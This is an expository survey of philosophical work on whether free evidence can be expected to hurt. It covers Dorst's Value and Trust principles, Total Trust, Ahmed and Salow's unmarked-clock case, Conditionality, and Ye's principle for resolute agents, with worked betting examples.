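Dorst proves that Value entails Trust in every probability frame. The result also covers evidence that includes everything you have now and perhaps more, such as the evidence you would have after looking. He calls this extended principle Informed Trust.

To prove this, suppose that Trust fails. Then for some p, q and t, your credence in q is below t, given p and given that P(q | p) is at least t. Someone can offer you a bet that is void unless p is true. It wins you slightly more than 1 − t dollars if q is true and loses you t dollars if q is false. If t is 0.8, you stand to win a little over 20 cents or lose 80. If the extra winnings are small enough, the evidence supports taking the bet exactly when P(q | p) is at least t, and by your own credences the bet loses money on average in those cases. So you expect to do worse by following the evidence than by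 declining the bet.

Dorst proves the converse only for prior frames. If Informed Trust holds at every world of such a frame, then Value does too, and both hold exactly when the evidence sets form the tree-like structures described earlier.

Gaifman's circle shows why Informed Trust must hold at every world. The circle is a prior frame, and someone who thinks its three worlds equally likely satisfies Trust with respect to what she will learn. Yet the bet with a prize of $2 shows that looking can hurt her. The trouble is with her later credences. At the first world, she becomes certain that she is at the first or second world. Trust requires her credence in this to be at most one half, conditional on her evidence supporting a credence of only one half, but she remains certain even on that condition.

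For probability frames in general, Dorst conjectured that Informed Trust at a world was enough for Value there. He turned out to be wrong.

### A bet that Trust does not rule out

Two of Dorst's later coauthors, Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson, used a computer to find a counterexample. It has three worlds, and your evidence supports a different function at each. You can accept or decline a bet that pays $29 at the first world but loses $3 at the second and $13 at the third.

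| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Expected value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| your credences | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −$0.26 |
| supported at world 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | $6.90 |
| supported at world 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | $0.30 |
| supported at world 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | $0.60 |

The evidence supports accepting the bet at every world, so if you follow it, you are certain to accept. Value therefore fails, because by your own credences accepting loses you 26 cents on average, and you could decline instead.

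Your credences nevertheless satisfy Trust. For example, you know that your evidence supports a credence of at least 0.15 in the first world, and your credence is 0.17. Given that it supports at least 0.30, you must be at the first or third world, and your credence in the first rises to 0.17/0.44, or about 0.39. Given that it supports at least 0.45, you are certain of the first world. The same check succeeds for every other proposition and every conditional credence.

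This does not contradict Dorst's theorem, because the frame is not a prior frame. In a prior frame, candidates that leave the same worlds open are the same function, but here three different candidates all leave every world open.

### Total Trust

In the counterexample, you agree with your evidence well enough about every proposition, but you disagree about how much the bet is worth. Dorst and colleagues therefore extend the principle from propositions to quantities. A quantity is anything that has a numerical value at each world, such as the payoff of a bet or the number of inches of rain next week. Your estimate of it is its expected value by your credences. Write Est(X) for your estimate of X, and Estₚ(X) for the estimate your evidence supports. Total Trust says that, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

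Est(X | Estₚ(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Simple Trust is a special case of Total Trust, because we can treat a proposition as a quantity that is 1 where the proposition is true and 0 where it is false. Your estimate of that quantity is your credence in the proposition. Total Trust also entails Trust and New Reflection. In the mirror image of Total Trust, your estimate should be at most t given that the evidence supports an estimate of at most t.

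The counterexample violates Total Trust. You know that your evidence supports an estimate of at least 30 cents for the bet, since every candidate does. You already know this, so being given it leaves your estimate at −26 cents.

Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust is equivalent to Value in every probability frame with finitely many worlds. The argument from Value to Total Trust again uses a bet. Suppose Total Trust fails for X, so that your estimate of X, given that the evidence supports an estimate of at least t, is below t. Then some sum s below t exceeds both your conditional estimate and every candidate's estimate that is below t. Suppose you must choose between X and a guaranteed s. The evidence supports choosing X exactly when its estimate is at least t, and in those cases you expect X to be worth less than s. Otherwise you get s. So you expect less from following the evidence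 than from simply taking s, and Value fails.

For the other direction, consider a choice between two options, A and B, and let X be how much better B does than A. Leaving ties aside, the evidence supports B exactly when the estimate of X based on it is positive. By Total Trust, you expect B to do better conditional on that estimate being positive. Following the evidence differs from always choosing A only in these cases, so you expect following it to do at least as well. The same reasoning applies to always choosing B.

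If there are more than two options, let S be what you will get by following the evidence. Suppose, for contradiction, that you expect some fixed option to do better than S. By the mirror image of Total Trust, at least one candidate must also give that option a positive expected advantage over S. Let α be the largest expected advantage over S that any candidate gives to any option, and let O be that option. Any candidate that gives O this advantage must support choosing O, because otherwise the option it did support would have an even larger one. So wherever the supported estimate of O's advantage is α, following the evidence means choosing O, and O's actual advantage is zero. Given that the evidence supports an estimate of at least α, your own estimate is therefore zero, which violates Total Trust.

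The equivalence depends on precise credences. Molinari proves that people with imprecise credences satisfy a version of Total Trust towards the credences they will have after learning which member of a partition is true. Yet they may still pay to avoid learning which member is true.

### Why propositions are not enough

Dorst and colleagues explain the difference between the principles with a triangle whose corners stand for the three worlds. Each probability function is a point in the triangle, and the more probability it gives to a world, the closer the point is to that world's corner.

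The functions that give some proposition a particular credence, say 0.3, lie on a straight line parallel to one side of the triangle. Those that give it a particular conditional credence lie on a line through a corner. Those that give a quantity a particular estimate also lie on a straight line, which can run in any direction depending on the quantity we choose.

Every such line cuts the triangle in two. Total Trust requires that, for every cut, your credences conditional on the evidence's function being on one side are on that side too. Simple Trust requires this only for cuts parallel to a side, and Trust adds cuts through a corner. In the counterexample, the three candidates form a small triangle inside the large one, and your credences lie just outside it. The line on which the bet is worth nothing separates your credences from all three candidates. No line parallel to a side or through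 a corner does this, because each of your credences, conditional or unconditional, lies within the range of the candidates' corresponding credences.

With only two worlds, the picture is a line segment and a cut is a point on it. Your credence in one world then determines your estimate of every quantity, so Simple Trust is enough. Simple Trust can fall short only with three or more worlds.

Requiring agreement about every region, including those with curved boundaries, would be too strict even for ordinary evidence. Suppose you know that your evidence will settle whether q is true, so the credence it supports is either 0 or 1. You have no reason to move your own credence to 0 or 1 before you see the evidence. You can reasonably hold any average of the credences your evidence might support, so a principle of this kind should concern only regions that contain every average of their points.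 Reflection is equivalent to requiring agreement about all such regions. Total Trust requires it only when the area outside the region also contains every average of its points, which is true only if the boundary is straight.

### Expected accuracy

You can also value evidence because you want accurate opinions, even when you have nothing to decide. Epistemologists measure accuracy with scores that penalize a credence for its distance from the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. They usually require the score to be strictly proper, which means that you always expect your own credence to score better than any other particular credence.

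Dorst and colleagues report a theorem of Benjamin Levinstein's that you satisfy Simple Trust with respect to a proposition exactly when, on every continuous, strictly proper score that rewards being closer to the truth, you expect the credence your evidence supports to be at least as accurate as yours. Levinstein's *Accuracy, Deference, and Chance* (2023) defends a similar principle about objective chance on grounds of accuracy. That principle also permits chances to be modest and is stronger than its "new" counterpart.

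In the counterexample with the $29 prize, you expect your evidence to be more accurate than you are about every proposition, but still expect to lose money by following it. This looks odd if we follow evidence because it is more accurate. Dorst and colleagues resolve the oddity by scoring estimates of quantities as well as credences. Building on work by Catrin Campbell-Moore, they prove that you satisfy Total Trust with respect to a quantity exactly when you expect the estimate your evidence supports to be at least as accurate as yours on every strictly proper score for estimates.

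In the counterexample, some scores for estimates favour your own opinion about the bet over the evidence's. One such score depends mostly on whether an estimate is on the right side of zero. On that score, your expected penalty is 1.082, and the evidence's is 1.107.

This result needs the full range of scores, because following your evidence can improve your expected score on one of them and still lose you money on a bet. Take the best-known, the Brier score, which is the squared distance from the truth. Suppose your credences in three worlds are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. At the first and second worlds, your evidence supports 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and at the third it supports the credences you already have. The expected Brier penalty for your current credence in the first world is 0.24, while the expected penalty for the credence your evidence supports is only 0.165. But now consider a bet that wins 15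 cents at the first world and loses 85 cents at the others. You would decline it on your current credences. If you follow your evidence, you accept it at the first two worlds, for an expected loss of 2.5 cents.

Someone who thinks the Brier score is the only correct measure of accuracy must therefore accept that evidence can be more accurate in expectation and still be worse to act on. Dorst and colleagues take this as a reason to admit many measures. A sceptic could reply that a score that depends mainly on which side of zero an estimate falls is little more than a bet. In that case, the theorem restates the practical result in other terms and gives it little independent support.

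### Which evidence passes the test

Dorst and colleagues also show that Value holds if and only if your credences are a weighted average of the candidates you leave open and each of those candidates is what they call modestly informed. A candidate is modestly informed if it is a weighted average of the other candidates it leaves open and the function it would become on learning that it is the one your evidence supports.

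They suggest a way to understand this for cases of disagreement. Several people reason about the same evidence, each reaches an initial verdict, and they then realize that they may have made mistakes. The person who in fact reasoned well should end up somewhere between her initial verdict and the final opinions of the others. She may keep her verdict or move a long way towards the others, but her doubts should not move her in any other direction.

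A small push of that kind can cause harm. Suppose the evidence supports credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in the three worlds at the first world, and 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 at the third. The candidates pass the test if the credences at the second world are 5/16, 8/16 and 3/16, but fail if they are 6/16, 8/16 and 2/16, even though every candidate still gives the true world more probability than any other. In the failing case, suppose you think the three worlds equally likely and are offered a bet that wins $5 at the first, loses $1 at the second and loses $10 at the third. You would decline it without the evidence, and you would also decline it with the evidence at the first and third worlds. At the second world, the bet seems to be worth 12.5 cents, so you accept it and lose $1.

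In the $29 prize case, by contrast, all three candidates are modestly informed. The only problem is that your own credences are not an average of theirs.

We can also apply the test to the two paintings, where you recognize a real painting as real but not a fake one as fake. If both are fake, your evidence supports a credence of 1/4 in each of the four possibilities. To build this as an average, we need to give 1/4 to "only the first is real". The candidate for that possibility puts only half of its weight there, so it needs a weight of 1/2. The candidate for "only the second is real" needs the same. But each candidate puts the other half of its weight on "both are real", which ends up with 1/2 instead of 1/4. The same double counting made looking at both paintings harmful.

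The principle fails for a simpler reason in Ahmed and Salow's clock case. With the hand at 52, your evidence supports a credence of 1/3 in each of 51, 52 and 53. The candidates for 51 and 53 can have no weight in the average, because they give some probability to 50 and 54 respectively, which your evidence at 52 rules out. That leaves only certainty that the hand is at 52, which does not match the credences your evidence supports. The same reasoning explains why a sharper peak did not remove the harm.

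But suppose a glance never rules out any position. With the hand at 52, it supports a credence of about 1/3 in 52 and 1/6 in each neighbour, halving with each further step round the dial. This function is exactly 0.2 times certainty in 52, plus 0.4 times the candidate for 51, plus 0.4 times the candidate for 53. All 60 candidates are therefore modestly informed, and if you begin by thinking every position equally likely, your credences are their average. By the theorem, looking at this clock can never be expected to hurt, even though you still cannot tell exactly what your evidence supports.

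Looking is harmless only if the credences fall gradually enough. If they followed a narrow bell curve, the candidates for nearby positions would give far too much probability to remote positions, and some gamble, perhaps with enormous stakes, would make looking harmful again. Inexact eyesight does not by itself make a glance harmful, so someone who wants to keep Good's theorem can accept that we read the clock inexactly, provided that a glance supports credences that fall gradually enough and never reach zero. She then has to give up the assumption that we learn a proposition from a glance and conditionalize on it, and explain why perception should support credences of just this kind.

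## The view that the advice should change: acting on answers and keeping to plans

Someone who accepts that free evidence can be expected to hurt still has to explain why looking before you act is usually good advice. Perhaps looking is normally a means to something else that can never be expected to hurt, and we should recommend that other thing instead. Ahmed and Salow think we should recommend making your act depend on the facts, whether or not you learn them. Ye recommends getting more plans to choose from and keeping to the best one.

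### Making your act depend on an answer

Ahmed and Salow call their replacement Conditionality, the principle that a rational agent makes her act depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can freely do so. They define a question as a partition whose members are its possible complete answers. For example, the complete answers to "Who came to the party?" include "no one", "only John" and "only John and Mary".

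Suppose you must bet on heads or tails before someone tosses a coin. If you can make your bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow, you have four options: heads if it rains and tails if it doesn't, the other way round, heads whatever the weather, or tails whatever the weather. The last two don't actually depend on the weather, but they matter because they are your two original options, so you still have both.

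You can act on the answer to a question without learning it. Ahmed and Salow imagine that you place your bet through a computer that can detect what the coin is made of. You can program it to bet on heads for one material and tails for another, even if you never find out which material it is. Conditionality supports using the computer, although Good's theorem doesn't apply because you observe nothing.

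The restriction to partitions resembles Good's assumption, but the reason for it is different. Suppose someone tells you to buy a car if it is Japanese and not to buy it if it has four-wheel drive. You cannot follow both instructions if the car is a Toyota Land Cruiser, which meets both conditions, and you have no instruction if it is a Citroën 2CV, which meets neither. So the conditions in a set of instructions have to form a partition, whatever evidence is like.

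The proof is short. Let M be your menu and Q a question. A conditional act is a function f that assigns an act from M to each answer to Q. Exactly one answer is true at each world, so f has a definite payoff there, namely the payoff of the act it assigns to the true answer. Write M^Q for the menu of all such conditional acts. For every act a in M, one of them assigns a to every answer, and it pays the same as a at every world. So M^Q includes everything in M. Now let V be any function that gives higher numbers to acts you prefer. The maximum of V over a menu is at least its maximum over any part of that menu, so

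max V over M ≤ max V over M^Q.

By your present preferences, then, the best conditional act is at least as good as the best act on the original menu.

The proof requires only that numbers can represent your preferences, which means that you never strictly prefer each of two acts to the other and that your weak preferences are transitive. V need not be expected utility, and the proof assumes nothing about how you learn or update. So someone with the Allais preferences can accept Conditionality, even though she will sometimes turn down free evidence.

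### The clock again

On the unmarked clock, the bookmaker lets you buy ODD, EVEN or nothing. A conditional act assigns one of these three acts to each of the two answers to the question whether the hand's position is odd, so there are nine conditional acts. The table gives the expected gain from each, in cents.

| | buy ODD if even | buy EVEN if even | buy nothing if even |
|---|---|---|---|
| **buy ODD if odd** | −10 | 40 | 20 |
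| **buy EVEN if odd** | −60 | −10 | −30 |
| **buy nothing if odd** | −30 | 20 | 0 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right contains the three original options, the best of which is to buy nothing. A device that detects the parity of the hand's position and buys the winning bet earns you 40 cents for certain, and you don't need to learn where the hand was. If you look and then choose, you always buy the losing bet, which is the worst of the nine conditional acts.

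So looking makes your bet depend on the answer to a question. Ahmed and Salow point out that it also makes your bet depend on the answer to "What did I learn?", which has 60 possible answers. But you cannot choose how your bet depends on that answer, because the glance doesn't tell you what it is.

### How Good's theorem follows from Conditionality

Ahmed and Salow identify two further premises that together with Conditionality give Good's theorem.

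- Questions: every observation provides the complete answer to some question that you could specify beforehand.
- Equivalence: for a rational agent, learning the answer to Q and then choosing from M leads to the same outcome as choosing from M^Q.

Suppose you can make a free observation. By the first premise, it will answer some question Q. By Conditionality, choosing from M^Q is at least as good as choosing from M now. By the second premise, looking and then choosing from M has the same outcome as choosing from M^Q. So looking first is at least as good as choosing now.

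The first premise fails for the clock, because the things you might learn from it overlap and so cannot all be complete answers to one question. The second premise fails for someone with the Allais preferences, who can learn the complete answer to a question and then choose an act that she would not have assigned to that answer beforehand.

Conditionality lacks most of the practical content of Good's advice. According to Good's theorem, a person in front of a clock should look at it. To apply Conditionality, she must first work out whether looking would make her act depend on an answer in the way she would choose, and she can't do that without relying on the disputed account of what she learns from a glance. She also needs a way to make her act depend on facts she can't observe, and people seldom have a computer that will do this for them.

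One of Ye's two complaints is that Conditionality is too weak even when evidence forms a partition, because you can comply with it by deciding now. Your act then depends, vacuously, on the answer to a trivial question, such as whether a double-headed coin would land heads. This complaint seems unfair, because the principle covers every question that you can freely make your act depend on, including what a tipster will predict. The proof also extends to comparisons between questions. If one question divides the possibilities more finely than another, any conditional act based on the coarser question is also available with the finer one, so the finer question is at least as good.

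Ye's other complaint, that Conditionality gives no guidance about evidence that doesn't form a partition, is harder to answer. Looking at Salow's painted wall can never be expected to hurt and is sometimes worth a lot, but Conditionality doesn't explain why.

### Resolute choice

Before you make an observation, you can plan what to do after each possible outcome. Once you have made it, you may no longer want to follow the plan. If you are resolute, you still carry out the plan that was best by your earlier preferences. If you are what decision theorists call sophisticated, you predict what you will prefer later and make your present choice taking that as fixed. The agent in Ahmed and Salow's example is sophisticated. She foresees that after looking she will prefer the losing bet, so she doesn't look. Ye observes that the existing arguments that opaque evidence can hurt all assume a sophisticated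 agent.

Philosophers disagree about which kind of agent is rational. It seems inconsistent to think that the best plan is to do a if some event happens, and then not to do a when it happens. But a resolute person sometimes has to act in a way she no longer thinks best. Ye takes no side and makes resoluteness a condition of her principle, the Comparative Value of Evidence for the Resolute. Suppose you can perform either of two free experiments before a decision. According to the principle, you should prefer the more informative one if you are certain that, whichever you perform, you will follow the plan you now most prefer among those it makes available. Deciding now counts as performing an experiment that tells you nothing, so a version of Good's advice follows as a special case.

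You don't have to be certain that you will update rationally. If a commitment device will hold you to your plan, your later credences won't affect what you do.

### Which experiments are more informative

Suppose you can consult one of two weather forecasters before deciding whether to take an umbrella. One is right 90% of the time, whether it rains or not, and the other 80%. Ye points out that plans that seem the same with either forecaster, such as taking the umbrella only if the forecast is rain, have different results. If you follow this plan with the better forecaster, you take the umbrella on 90% of wet days and 10% of dry ones, and no plan based on the worse forecaster can achieve that.

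You can, however, use the better forecaster to imitate the worse one by taking the umbrella with probability 7/8 after a forecast of rain and 1/8 after a forecast of dry weather. On wet days you then take it with probability 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8, and on dry days with probability 0.1 × 7/8 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.2. You would get the same probabilities by taking the umbrella whenever the worse forecaster predicted rain.

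In general, one experiment is more informative than another if you can reproduce the second by adding random noise to the results of the first, but not the other way round. The noise must not depend on the facts you are interested in. Ye proves that this holds exactly when, in every decision, the first experiment lets you achieve every pattern of action that the second does, and in at least one decision it lets you achieve a further pattern. She credits the statistician David Blackwell with a similar result from 1951. One half of the proof follows the umbrella example, since you can perform the first experiment, add the noise yourself, and follow any plan you had for the second.

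The case for Ye's principle is then the same as the case for Conditionality. The best plan on a longer list can't be worse than the best plan on part of it. Resoluteness ensures that you carry out the best plan, so by assuming it we stipulate much of what the Equivalence premise was supposed to provide.

The principle applies to the two paintings and the 45-cent bet that paid $1 if both were real, where looking at both did worse than looking at just one. Looking at both is more informative, and it is also better if you can follow any plan based on your evidence. The plan to buy the bet only if your evidence is that both paintings are real is worth a quarter of 55 cents, or 13.75 cents. The criterion doesn't rank every pair of experiments, though. Looking only at the first painting is neither more nor less informative than looking only at the second, so we can't use the principle to choose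 between them.

### Decision theories other than expected utility

Ye also wants the principle to hold for people who don't maximize expected utility. Her example uses Lara Buchak's theory, which allows for risk aversion. In this theory, you value a gamble by starting with its worst payoff and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability that you will do at least that well. In Ye's example, the function squares that probability.

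| State | Probability | L1 pays | L2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1/6 | 2 | −1 |
| second | 1/3 | 1 | 4 |
| third | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

You value L1 at (1/2)² + (1/6)², or about 0.28, and L2 at about 0.14, so you prefer L1. You can find out for free whether the third state obtains. If it does, both gambles pay nothing. If it doesn't, you will value L1 at about 1.11 and L2 at about 1.22, so you will switch to L2. A sophisticated person foresees this and prefers not to find out, because the result would be the same as choosing L2 now. A resolute person keeps to L1 whatever she learns, so she loses nothing by finding out.

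The argument needs only the weak assumption that adding options to a menu never makes an unacceptable option acceptable. Most rivals to expected utility theory satisfy this assumption, but Ye mentions an exception, a theory on which you choose so as to limit your regret.

### Following a plan when you cannot identify its trigger

On the unmarked clock, the best plan before you look seems to be to buy EVEN if your evidence is "51 to 53", ODD if it is "52 to 54", and so on round the dial. If you followed this plan exactly, you would be certain to gain 40 cents, as you would with the device. But when the hand is at 52, you can't tell that your evidence is "51 to 53", so it is unclear how you could follow the plan.

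Ye answers that the trigger for a plan should be what you take your evidence to be, or whatever interpretation of it guides your actions. You may be unable to tell what that interpretation is, but this doesn't matter as long as your actions respond to it. You can still be wrong about what your evidence is, and you have to allow for such mistakes when you compare plans.

She works this out for the clock with four positions. Suppose you identify your evidence correctly with probability 0.8, and otherwise mistake it for the evidence you would get at one of the two neighbouring positions. You lose 40 cents on average if you buy the bet that your apparent evidence favours, but gain 20 cents on average if you plan to buy the other bet. So if you are certain to keep to that plan, you should look.

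The result depends on the probability r that you identify your evidence correctly. When you misidentify it, you always mistake it for the evidence of a neighbouring position, which has the opposite parity. So buying the bet your apparent evidence favours is worth 40 − 100r cents, and buying the other is worth 100r − 60 cents.

| r | buy the favoured bet | buy the other bet | best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
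| 1 | −60 | 40 | buy the other bet |
| 0.8 | −40 | 20 | buy the other bet |
| 0.5 | −10 | −10 | buy nothing |
| 1/3 | 7 | −27 | buy the favoured bet |

A resolute person never loses on average by looking, because she can always plan to buy nothing. But how much she gains and which bet she should buy depend on r. The first row matches Ahmed and Salow's description, in which a person's choices depend without error on her actual evidence, even though she cannot tell what it is.

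The last row fits the clock example in *Updating Without Evidence* (Isaacs and Russell 2022). You guess the hand's position, and your guess is right one time in three and one position off otherwise. You don't need special resolve to keep to your plan in this case, because the bet you should plan to buy is also the one you will prefer after looking.

Isaacs and Russell show that on such a clock you can be sure of following a plan only if it prescribes the same thing at every position. You might mistakenly do at 51 or 53 what the plan prescribes at 52, so to rule out that mistake it must prescribe the same thing at all three. The same reasoning applies to each neighbouring position, all the way round the dial. They conclude that we should judge plans by what would happen if we adopted them, including any mistakes we would make in following them. Ye evaluates plans on the clock in the same way.

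It is doubtful that the second row fits the clock as Ahmed and Salow describe it. If your actions can respond differently to 52 than to 51 or 53, and are right four times in five, then you are better at telling these positions apart than your supposed evidence implies. A defender of opaque evidence could reply that your actions can be more sensitive to the hand's position than your evidence is. But if a plan has to depend on a guess that is right only one time in three, a resolute person can expect to gain only 7 cents by looking.

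### Are you required to keep to the plan?

In *Just as Planned*, Zendejas Medina (2023) argues that you need not carry out a plan if you have not learned that its condition holds. Suppose you decide during a poker game that you should raise if you have the best hand. You do have the best hand, but you can't see the other players' cards, and their behaviour suggests that one of them has a better hand. You are clearly not required to raise.

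The same reasoning applies to the clock. With the hand at 52, your evidence is "51 to 53", but you have not learned that this is your evidence. So you need not carry out the plan to buy EVEN if that is your evidence. You have learned only that the hand is at 51, 52 or 53, and Zendejas Medina holds that you should follow the plan that was best for exactly what you learned. Before looking, you would have said that ODD was the best bet if the hand was at one of those positions, because it wins at two of the three. So you buy ODD and lose 60 cents.

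This version of keeping to your plans therefore leads to the same certain loss as sophisticated choice. Each of the 60 plans is best for its own condition. But the conditions overlap, so the plans don't combine into a single plan that you could have compared with buying nothing.

Ye can accept all this, because she doesn't claim that rational people must be resolute. But this limits whom her advice can help. When evidence forms a partition and you maximize expected utility, conditionalizing is enough for you to carry out the best plan, so Good's advice applies to anyone who will respond rationally to what she learns. Ye's principle, when evidence is opaque, applies only if you are certain that you will keep to your plan even when you would rather do something else. One could try to remove the need for such resolve by replacing conditionalization. Schoenfield's *Conditionalization Does Not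 Maximize Expected Accuracy* (2017) shows that expected accuracy favours conditionalizing on the fact that you learned a proposition rather than on the proposition itself, and Ye notes that the rule in Gallow's *Updating for Externalists* (2021) would lead you to carry out the best plan anyway. But someone who conditionalizes on her evidence, acts on her credences at the time and has no commitment device should still decline to look at Ahmed and Salow's clock.

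## Does a foreseeable loss refute an account of evidence?

Both sides can agree that if a glance at the unmarked clock gives you the evidence Ahmed and Salow describe, and you act on it, you will lose 60 cents. Dorst concludes that no glance could give you such evidence. Williamson and Das see no reason to give up opaque evidence, and Das concludes that free evidence sometimes hurts. Logic alone doesn't favour either conclusion. Dorst needs a reason to think that following your evidence must be expected to help, and that reason has to be strong enough to outweigh the drawbacks of his view elsewhere.

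### Choosing the worst available option

Dorst's argument applies to evidence you already have, so you can't avoid it by declining to look. After a glance at the clock, you still know that your evidence supports the losing bet wherever the hand is. So you are certain that you will lose 60 cents if you buy whichever bet it supports.

Dorst calls evidence like this "effacing". You should be sure that a claim is true exactly when your evidence supports a low credence in it, as with the anti-expert shared by Sybil and Phan. He thinks that a theory that permits such evidence cannot explain why anyone should conform to their evidence, since doing so is certain to lose you money and make you less accurate. At every position of the hand, your evidence supports a credence of 1/3 in the true parity, so you would be closer to the truth if you kept your credence at 1/2.

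One could object that being rational can make you worse off on any theory. Suppose someone will empty your bank account if and only if your credences are rational. You can then be sure that rationality will make you poorer, but nobody thinks this refutes a theory of rationality. Dorst replies that in the bank case you end up poorer whichever option you choose. In the clock case, you can still avoid any loss by buying nothing, and you lose only because you choose the worst available option. He says a theory may let you know that being rational will lead you to be hurt, but not that it will lead you "to hurt yourself".

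Dorst also considers whether God could create effacing evidence by decree. Suppose God arranges that the rational credence in a claim is high exactly when the claim is false, and then tells you so. If she is describing the evidence you had before she spoke, you can update on what she says, and nothing implies that the rational credence after updating is still high exactly when the claim is false. If she is describing the rational response to her own announcement, Dorst sees no more reason to believe her than if she announced that the rational response was to believe a contradiction.

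These replies seem right about announcements, but they don't help with the clock. To read the clock, you only need to know how the dial works and how good your eyesight is, and you have already taken both into account. So Dorst has to reject the description of the evidence a glance gives you. He accepts this, and holds that any theory that leads to effacing evidence must be wrong, including natural versions of Williamson's model of the clock.

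The argument covers only certain losses, so it does not apply to Das's case of the coloured wall, where you have a 0.8 chance of losing nothing. Dorst admits that it is also too coarse to single out his own principle. He therefore argues further that Value is the least we could mean by treating evidence as a guide. If Value fails, then in some decision you expect a person who follows your evidence to do worse than one who ignores it, so you have no reason to follow it in that decision. Like Good's theorem, Value ignores the cost of using the evidence. It also ignores the risk of misusing it.

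He also has an argument that doesn't involve bets. Suppose your evidence could make you confident both that the top spoon is longer and that you shouldn't be confident of this. You then learn that your colleague, who has the same evidence, is less confident. This might convince you that your evidence doesn't support confidence, but you could stay confident anyway, because you already thought you were right despite the evidence. If we should take disagreement seriously, evidence can't support such a state. Yet it does in Ahmed and Salow's clock example, where, with the hand at 52, you are 2/3 confident that its position is odd and that your evidence favours even.

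This gives Dorst an independent reason to accept some link between what you believe and what you think your evidence supports. A link weaker than Value could still explain why disagreement matters.

### What the evidence supports and what it is wise to do

Williamson thinks that rational people can find themselves in positions of this kind. Suppose it is rational for Hamlet to do something if and only if he knows a certain fact, and this is clear to him. He does know the fact, but it is almost certain on his evidence that he doesn't, as can happen with a finely divided dial. Williamson says it is rational for Hamlet to act. Hamlet's misleading evidence about whether acting is rational gives him a good excuse for holding back but doesn't justify it. Williamson grants that Hamlet is in a bad predicament, but asks why we should expect a theory of knowledge to rule out such predicaments for rational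 agents, or trust a theory that did.

Hamlet's situation is less extreme than the clock case, since he isn't certain to lose by acting. But it raises the same conflict, which Lasonen-Aarnio presents as a paradox in *Enkrasia or evidentialism?* Two plausible ideas conflict if your evidence can mislead you about what it supports. The first is that an attitude is rational if and only if it reflects how strongly your evidence supports the claim in question. The second is that some combinations of attitudes are irrational, such as believing something while believing that it is irrational for you to believe it. Her subtitle, "Learning to love mismatch", indicates that she would give up the second, and Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio (2021) defend such mismatched beliefs in *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia*.

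In *New Rational Reflection and Internalism about Rationality*, Lasonen-Aarnio objects that principles of deference put controversial limits on the situations a person can be in. They also seem bound to accommodate some kinds of uncertainty about what is rational but not others. She was criticizing New Reflection, and Total Trust is more demanding. Dorst's own principle, Trust, allows you to be almost certain of something false about what your evidence supports. But if you should be sure of something, Trust forbids any doubt about whether you should be.

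If mismatch can be rational, we still need to explain why it looks so bad. Williamson, in *E = K, but what about R?*, distinguishes how well a person's evidence supports a belief from how good the cognitive dispositions that led her to form it are, and this distinction could explain it. Suppose a demon makes it look to someone as though there is blood on a knife. On Williamson's view, her evidence may not support her belief that there is blood on it, because she may know nothing relevant. But she formed the belief in a way that normally gives people knowledge, unlike someone who believes it on a whim. The reverse can also happen, as in Lasonen-Aarnio's cases of "unreasonable knowledge", which Williamson cites, where someone with bad dispositions comes to know something because her circumstances are lucky.

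Williamson doesn't apply the distinction to bets on the clock, but we can. If the hand is at 52, your evidence supports buying ODD. But someone disposed to bet on parity after a glance at such a clock loses every time, so it would be better to be disposed to refuse. Someone on Williamson's side can therefore keep her account of what the evidence is and still agree with Dorst that buying ODD is foolish.

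Dorst can reply by asking whether you should buy ODD. If you should, his complaint stands. If you should refuse, then you should not always choose the option with the highest expected utility on your evidence, and evidence loses part of its role in guiding action. I would refuse, because I would know when choosing that any bet I found attractive would lose.

The certain loss therefore counts against three claims taken together: a glance gives you this evidence, you should conditionalize on it, and you should maximize expected utility using the resulting credences. Dorst rejects the first claim, but Gallow rejects the second in *Updating for Externalists*. Gallow argues that people with opaque evidence could raise their credence in a claim as high as they liked by conditionalizing, whether or not the claim was true, and that this is not rational inquiry.

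### What it costs to require that evidence helps

Value requires positive access, as the clock shows. When the hand is at 52, you should be sure that it isn't at 54, but you shouldn't be sure that you should be. Consider a bet that wins $10 if the hand is at 54 and otherwise loses $1. Your evidence supports accepting the bet if the hand is at 53 and declining it if the hand is at 51 or 52. Given your credences at 52, a policy of doing whatever your evidence supports has a 1/3 chance of losing $1 and no chance of winning, so you expect to do better by declining regardless. We can construct a bet like this, with a large enough prize, whenever you are sure of something without being sure that you should be.

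This failure of Value is less obviously a defect. With the hand at 52, your evidence supports declining, so if you follow it, you decline and lose nothing. You expect a loss only from the policy of doing whatever your evidence supports, because you aren't sure what it supports. Dorst's complaint about choosing the worst available option is much weaker here than it was against buying ODD.

Williamson's margin-for-error argument is meant to show that positive access fails for knowledge. You know something about the hand's position only if it is also true at every position within your margin for error. With a margin of one position and the hand at 52, you can know that the hand isn't at 54. Suppose you also know that you know this. You know how your margin works, so you know that you would lack this knowledge if the hand were at 53, and you could infer that it isn't at 53. But you can't know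 that, because 53 is within your margin. If you always knew what you knew, you could repeat the inference and rule out 52, where the hand is.

Critics reply that you may not know how wide your margin is. Williamson argues that this wouldn't help much. Suppose your margin is in fact one position, but on your evidence there is a 0.2 chance that it is smaller and a 0.2 chance that it is larger. If it is larger, you don't know that the hand is from 51 to 53. If it is smaller, perhaps you do. If it is one position, the probability that you know this is 1/3, as before. So the probability on your evidence that you know it is at most 0.2 + 0.6 × 1/3, or 0.4, and you still can't be sure that you know what you know.

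Dorst thinks we have to choose between two popular views. One is knowledge-first epistemology, which treats knowledge as fundamental in explaining things like evidence and rational belief. The other is that you can be in a position to know something without being in a position to know that you know it. He says the natural way to connect knowledge with rational credence is that you should be sure of exactly what you are in a position to know. Since Value requires positive access, you must then be in a position to know that you know whatever you are in a position to know, which contradicts the second view. Dorst would keep knowledge-first epistemology because it has a large and systematic research programme behind it, while the other view rests mainly on margin-for-error arguments, which he says one can resist in several ways.

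You can avoid the choice by rejecting Value, or by denying that you should be sure of everything you are in a position to know. Williamson would also find it hard to give up only the view that Dorst wants to drop, because he thinks it is an instance of the more general claim that, for any non-trivial state, a person can be in that state without being in a position to know that they are.

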